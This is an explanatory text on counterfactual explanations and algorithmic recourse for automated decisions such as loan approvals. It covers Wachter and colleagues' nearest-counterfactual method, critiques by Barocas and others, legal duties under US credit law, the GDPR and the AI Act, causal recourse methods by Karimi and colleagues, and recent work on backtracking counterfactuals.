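Resampling leaves out the disagreement between the models that FADO averages. In the example with X and Y, every resample has a correlation close to 0.6, so the ideal output is close to 0.6 each time. The 95 percent interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.66 with 512 rows, and from about 0.59 to 0.61 with 10,000. The interval narrows as the data increase, but the true effect is still either 0 or 1.2.

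Results on real data are mixed. In 124 randomised trials, FADO's estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' own results, compared with 0.96 for CausalPFN, a model designed for that task. Flaxman and colleagues also used data from a marketing experiment that recorded whether customers visited a shop's website, and added a noisy copy of that outcome as an extra column. FADO estimated this column's effect at 1.03, with a 95 percent interval from 0.67 to 1.32. The true effect is zero, because changing a record of a visit does not change whether the customer visited.

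## Limits of counterfactual explanations

A bank can tell a rejected loan applicant what would have changed its decision, for example that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving such explanations for all automated decisions, favourable or not. The aim was to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time.

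The bank can check such a statement by running the network on the altered form. If the applicant takes the statement as advice, the ambiguity from the previous section applies again, because earning more may also change other things about them.

### The nearest counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of new values for some of the inputs that would have given a different score if all the other inputs had stayed the same. There are usually many of these, so they look for the one closest to the original input. If f is the network, x the original input and y′ the desired score, the counterfactual x′ is the solution of

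min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises missing the desired score, and d penalises moving away from the original input. A program keeps the network's weights fixed, adjusts x′ in small steps, and increases λ until the score is close enough to y′. It repeats this from several random starting points, which can produce different solutions for the applicant to choose from.

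The recommended distance is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies in the data. Suppose this is £10,000 for income and two years for length of employment. A raise of £5,000 and one more year in the job then both count as a distance of 0.5. Adding up absolute differences also tends to give solutions that change only a few features, which are easier to communicate.

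The choice of distance can determine whether the explanation makes sense. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With ordinary squared distance, the counterfactual had a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the recommended distance, it changed only the exam score, to 34.9.

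For both Black students, the nearest counterfactual raised their exam score and changed their race to white. This is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But an explanation that doesn't mention race is not evidence that race had no effect, because it describes only one way to change the prediction.

When the inputs are independent, the features that a counterfactual changes to reverse a decision always include an actual cause of that decision. But they may not be a minimal set, because the search minimises the total distance rather than the number of features changed, and small changes to two features can give a smaller distance than a large change to one.

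Wachter and colleagues give several reasons for not using a causal model. People can use the explanations to check their data for mistakes, and it is reasonable to treat such mistakes as independent. Accurate causal models are also very hard to build and to explain to the public. In their second experiment, on diabetes risk, a causal model would have to capture how age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect one another. They accept that such a model could help a doctor choose a treatment, but they wanted to show how much is possible with minimal assumptions.

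The argument that counterfactual explanations help people correct mistakes is convincing, because correcting a form changes one entry and leaves the rest alone. The argument doesn't extend to people who want a better decision next time, since few changes to a person's life affect only one entry.

### Adversarial examples and plausibility

Searching for the nearest counterfactual is almost the same as a well-known attack on classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier give it a different label. DeepFool, a program for creating them, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its label. Wachter and colleagues call the result "a counterfactual by a different name".

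For a photo of a cat, the nearest counterfactual might be a picture that looks identical to us but that the network labels "dog". It correctly shows what would have changed the label, but it doesn't explain what in the original photo led the network to its label. Wachter and colleagues suggest that this happens because the altered picture lies slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that a counterfactual should be a possible input as well as a close one.

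There are several ways to exclude unrealistic counterfactuals:

- **Change few features.** Most attacks make tiny changes to many pixels, which the distance above discourages. This isn't a complete solution, since researchers have also fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel.
- **Limit each feature's range.** In the diabetes experiment, Wachter and colleagues kept every value within the range found in the training data. This still allows impossible combinations, such as ten pregnancies at the age of 21.
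- **Require plausibility.** Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe methods that add the constraint x′ ∈ P, where P contains only plausible inputs. P might consist of the regions where real data are common, and some methods choose the counterfactual from actual cases in the dataset.

For photographs, Wachter and colleagues thought in 2017 that researchers would first need a better description of what real images have in common.

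Plausibility constraints make explanations more useful to applicants, but they also hide some facts about the network. If a trivial change to an unusual form reverses the decision, an auditor should know. A plausible change may also be one that a person cannot make. As Karimi and colleagues point out, the data may well include someone similar with a higher credit score, but nobody can change their credit score directly.

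### Hidden assumptions

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions that people make when they expect these explanations to be useful.

**Changing a feature requires an action, which can change other features too.** Suppose a lender considers income and length of employment, and tells an applicant to earn $5,000 more. The applicant moves to a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment, and the lender rejects them again. If they had waited for a raise in their old job, both features would have improved, and less than $5,000 might have been enough. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2021) use a similar case in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* to argue that explanations should also specify what must not change.

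**The data determine which changes count as equal in size.** Suppose an applicant could qualify with either $8,000 more income or one more year of employment. If a year counts as much as $5,000 in one lender's data, the extra year is the nearer counterfactual. If it counts as much as $10,000 in another's, the extra income is nearer. The two lenders would give different advice even if their decision rules were identical. Neither scale reflects how hard each change would be for this applicant, and that difficulty varies from person to person.

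A counterfactual explanation can leave out how the change it suggests would affect the rest of a person's life. Advice to stay in a job longer to qualify for a loan is poor if the applicant needs to leave for better health insurance. An applicant might prefer to earn more, even if that counterfactual is further from their current situation, because a higher income has benefits well beyond the loan.

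**Counterfactual advice can fail if the model isn't stable, monotonic and binary.** Lenders retrain their models, so the advice may be out of date by the time an applicant follows it. A model that isn't monotonic might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant could overshoot. Lenders also set interest rates, so a counterfactual that leads to an expensive loan may not help someone who wants a cheap one.

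According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues argue that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. This would protect applicants if the model is retrained, but not if the changes they make also affect other features.

The other problems are harder to solve. To give suitable advice, a lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, which would seriously invade their privacy. A lender that chooses which features to mention can also favor its own interests, for example by describing how to get the loan that earns it the most profit. Offering many counterfactuals gives applicants more control but reveals more of the model, which lenders want to keep secret. Verma and colleagues add that someone who can query a model many times may be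 able to infer information about the people in its training data.

### Legal duties to explain

In the United States, credit laws require lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, in practice no more than four. Barocas and colleagues explain that these reasons can differ from a counterfactual. The official guidance suggests naming the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The lender doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

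Suppose an applicant has a very low income and slightly too much debt, and that paying off a little debt would be enough to get the loan. The guidance would point to income, while the nearest counterfactual would point to debt. The counterfactual is more useful for reapplying. But counterfactual explanations are also meant to help people contest decisions, and the nearest one could hide the fact that a decision depended mostly on something the applicant can't change, such as race.

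The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to certain fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this includes the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most types of high-risk system listed in the Act, when a decision that relies on one of them significantly affects the person. Under the text adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026.

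### From explanation to recourse

Recourse means the actions a person can take to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Karimi and colleagues argue that a nearest counterfactual shows which feature values a person would need for a favourable decision, but not which actions would bring them about.

In their example, a bank approves a loan if salary plus five times savings is at least $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, which gives a total of $200,000. Savings depend on salary through the equation

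savings = 0.3 × salary + U,

where U is a background factor. For this applicant, abduction gives U = 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500.

| Change | Salary | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| salary entry raised by 25,000 | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 |
| savings raised by 5,000 | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 |
| salary raised by 10,000, savings follow | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 |

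If savings stay the same, the applicant needs a raise of $25,000. But in this model a raise also increases savings, so $10,000 is enough. An applicant told to find $25,000 might give up unnecessarily.

The nearer of the two options that treat the features as independent is an extra $5,000 in savings. Karimi and colleagues calculate that this takes about twice as much effort as the $10,000 raise. They measure effort as the size of each deliberate change divided by the feature's range, so they don't count the additional $3,000 in savings that follows the raise. An applicant who could borrow $5,000 from a relative would probably disagree that the savings are harder to get than the raise.

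An applicant can also combine actions. If they get a $5,000 raise and keep saving as usual, their savings rise by $1,500, and borrowing another $2,500 brings the total to $225,000. Karimi and colleagues call the borrowing an additive intervention because it adds to savings without replacing the equation that links savings to salary.

They prove that, in general, changing only the features named in a nearest counterfactual leads to exactly the predicted result only when those features don't affect any others. The side effects of a raise happen to help this applicant. When side effects are harmful, as when the new job resets the length of employment, an applicant can make every change the explanation lists and still fail.

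Karimi and colleagues also tested their method on a dataset of German borrowers. For a 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual was to be six years older. The causal method recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less credit, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 to 22 months. For 50 people whom the models classified as risky, the actions based on nearest counterfactuals required more effort on average than the causal method's, by 39 percent with one classifier and 65 percent with another.

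These figures are not evidence that the advice would work in real life. The researchers estimated the structural equations by linear regression and used the same equations to predict the results of each action. Under those equations, the causal method could not have done worse than the nearest counterfactual, because it chooses the action that takes the least effort among those that work, and its options include the action from the nearest counterfactual.

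### Recourse when the causal model is uncertain

Suppose the applicant above saves only 20 percent of any raise. The $10,000 raise then increases savings to $27,000, and the total is $85,000 + 5 × $27,000 = $220,000. The bank rejects the applicant again, although they followed the advice. They would have needed a raise of $12,500.

Saving another $5,000 would have worked whatever the rate, because savings don't affect salary in this model. The causal advice requires a smaller change by the paper's measure, but it depends on an equation that may be wrong.

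*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that guaranteeing recourse generally requires knowing the true equations, unless the action affects no other features. More data would not solve this, because the effect on an individual may not be identifiable. The paper therefore proposes two methods for finding actions that are likely to succeed, both of which require the causal graph but not the equations.

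The first method considers many possible equations. It assumes that each feature is some function of its causes plus normally distributed noise, and uses Gaussian processes, which assign probabilities to a whole range of curves according to how well they fit the data. This gives a probability distribution for how an action would change the applicant's other features. The program then looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

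E[h] − γ × SD[h] ≥ 0.5,

where h is the classifier's output for the changed applicant, 0.5 is the threshold for approval, and γ sets the level of caution. For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, γ = 2 requires about a 95 percent probability of approval. If savings rates of 0.2 and 0.3 were equally likely, a raise of $10,000 would fail this test and a raise of $12,500 would pass.

The second method requires no assumptions about the form of the equations. It estimates the average result of an action for people who share the applicant's values on every feature that the action doesn't affect. This estimate is interventional and doesn't use abduction. In the salary example, people typically save 30 percent of their salary, but this applicant has $2,500 more than that. The second method ignores the extra $2,500. A typical person needs a salary of $90,000 to reach the threshold, so by this method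 the applicant would need a raise of at least $15,000.

Karimi and colleagues tested both methods on an artificial loan model with seven variables. They knew the model's true equations, so they could check whether each recommended action led to approval. For comparison, they also fitted a single set of equations, either linear or curved, and treated it as correct. The table shows the percentage of actions that worked for each type of classifier.

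| Method | Linear classifier | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of linear equations | 19 | 80 | 94 |
| One set of curved equations | 41 | 87 | 92 |
| Many possible equations | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average over similar people | 94 | 95 | 100 |

With the linear classifier, advice based on one set of linear equations failed four times out of five. Considering many possible equations avoided these failures, and the recommended changes were only 4 to 17 percent larger. Averaging over similar people required larger changes. With the linear classifier, they were about 50 percent larger than someone who knew the true equations would have recommended.

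In smaller models with three variables, advice based on linear equations was valid only 54 percent of the time when the true relationships were curved. But a wrong assumption did not always make the advice less reliable. In a model where the noise was not additive, advice based on linear equations was valid 98 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for Gaussian processes.

Part of the advantage may come from the safety margin. The methods that use a single set of equations aim for the smallest action that just reaches the threshold, so a small error is enough to make it fail. Karimi and colleagues did not test these methods with a margin. They also gave every method the correct causal graph and assumed no hidden common causes, so we can't tell from the success rates what happens when an arrow is missing or points the wrong way.

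The better of the two methods depends on what the background factors represent. If the applicant's extra $2,500 comes from a lasting habit of saving, it makes sense to keep it in the calculation. If it was a one-off gift, they may not have it when they next apply, so the average over similar people is a better guide.

### Changing an equation or changing the past

The recourse methods above all replace an equation, whereas the backtracking counterfactuals from the first section change the background instead.

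*Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) gives the example of a factory with two production lines and a common stop signal that halts both. The signal is on and both lines have stopped. Would line B have kept running if line A had?

An intervention on A disconnects it from the signal and leaves the signal on, so B would still have stopped. Under the backtracking reading, A could have kept running only if the signal had been off, so B would have kept running too. The interventional answer is right for an engineer who wants to know what happens if someone overrides the stop on line A, while the backtracking answer is right for an investigator who wants to know what else would have been different on a day when line A ran normally.

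A bank's explanation can have the same ambiguity. Suppose it tells the applicant in the salary example that their savings should have been $30,000. Read as an intervention, this adds $5,000 to their savings and leaves their salary unchanged, so the total is exactly $225,000. But the applicant might imagine having saved more because they earned more. If U stays at $2,500, savings of $30,000 require a salary of about $91,700, and the total is about $241,700. The bank approves the loan under both readings, but the second describes someone with a higher salary.

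*Backtracking Counterfactuals* cites psychological research showing that people switch between the interventional and backtracking readings depending on the context. The paper treats the interventional reading as suited to questions about what to do, such as those of an applicant who needs to know the effects of an action, and backtracking as suited to diagnostic questions about how things could have turned out differently. Backtracking is also another way to address the problem of adversarial examples, because the structural equations can produce every counterfactual input it gives, though this protection depends on how accurate the equations are.

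#### Many possible histories

The main difficulty with backtracking is that several histories can lead to the same change. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* illustrates this with three equations:

- X = U₁
- Y = X + U₂
- Z = X + Y + U₃

The observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background factors are 1, 1 and −1. If an intervention had set Y to 3, X would have stayed at 1 and Z would have been 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. With backtracking, Y could have been 3 because U₂ was 2, which also gives Z = 3, because X was 2, which gives Z = 4, or because X and U₂ were both 1.5, which gives Z = 3.5.

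To choose among these, the analyst has to specify how plausible each alternative background is, given the actual one. Analysts commonly treat backgrounds as less likely the further they are from the actual one. If X and U₂ can vary equally easily, the most likely result is the compromise, with Z = 3.5.

Observational data generally can't determine these probabilities, because nobody observes the same case with two different backgrounds. Backtracking therefore requires an assumption beyond the SCM that an interventional counterfactual doesn't need.

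#### Methods from 2023 to 2026

Later methods try to make this choice manageable. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) applies backtracking to causal models built from neural networks, searching for alternative background conditions close to the actual ones. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 method that backtracks only as far as necessary and BRACE, a 2025 framework for explaining models. Halpern and Pass showed in 2025 that their definition of causation can allow or forbid backtracking depending on which variables the analyst holds fixed, so readings between the two are also possible.

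*Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (de Aguas and Jullum, October 2026) proposes that the analyst should first list the background factors that may change. The paper calls this list the scope, and every factor outside it keeps its actual value. The paper's example uses the same three equations and again supposes that Y had been 3.

| Scope | Result |
|---|---|
| U₂ | X = 1, Z = 3 |
| U₁ | X = 2, Z = 4 |
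| U₁ and U₂ | a range of values for X and Z |
| U₃ | impossible |

U₃ affects only Z, so changing it can't raise Y. Without a scope, U₃ would vary along with the other factors and needlessly make Z more uncertain. When all three factors vary equally easily, leaving U₃ out reduces the variance of Z by two thirds.

De Aguas and Jullum also tried the method on a standard dataset for predicting whether Americans earn more than $50,000 a year. They took 200 people whom a classifier had placed below this level and asked what would have been different if it had placed them above it. When only the background factor for education could change, education was higher in 99.6 percent of the alternative histories that led to the higher prediction. Working hours were longer in 76.6 percent and occupation differed in 63.3 percent, because both depend on education in the model.

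The figure for education partly reflects the scope, because if only the education factor can vary, any change in the prediction has to start with a change in education. The result does not show that education mattered more than other factors, although the near-uniform direction of the change is informative about the fitted model.

The assumed probabilities also had a large effect. The share of alternative histories that led to the higher prediction was 7.6 percent when the new education factor was independent of the person's actual one, and 3.2 percent when it had to stay close to it. De Aguas and Jullum therefore recommend trying several assumptions and reporting all the results.

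They also calculated the possible range for how often people who moved to the higher prediction had at least a bachelor's degree in the alternative history, without assuming how actual and alternative histories are paired. In 16 of 18 settings, the answer could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Knowing one more quantity, the probability that someone has the lower prediction in the actual history and the higher one in the alternative history, narrowed the typical range to about 12 percentage points.

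Liu and colleagues address cases where the facts don't determine the actual background. Suppose that Y = X + U₂ as before, but we know only that Y = 2. X and U₂ could be 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or many other pairs. To find what would have been different if Y had been 3, their method moves each possible pair to the nearest one that adds up to 3, which means adding 0.5 to both numbers. Each new pair keeps the probability of the original pair, so the answer is a distribution over histories. The method replaces the assumed probabilities with a measure of distance, but the analyst still has to choose that measure. Their experiments use synthetic data and assume that the SCM is known.

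*Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (Peña, 2026) uses backtracking to measure average effects. In the paper's example, an employee starts working from home because of new caring responsibilities. An intervention would change where they work but not their circumstances. The backtracking effect also includes any direct influence of the caring responsibilities on productivity, so it could be negative even if working from home is good for productivity.

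Peña regards the dependence on assumed probabilities as an advantage, because the probabilities can represent a policy. For example, a company could compare how subsidising home offices and offering flexible childcare would probably change its employees' circumstances. This works when someone can estimate the consequences of a real policy. A bank explaining a past rejection usually has no such policy, so it would have to decide for itself which alternative past to describe to the applicant.
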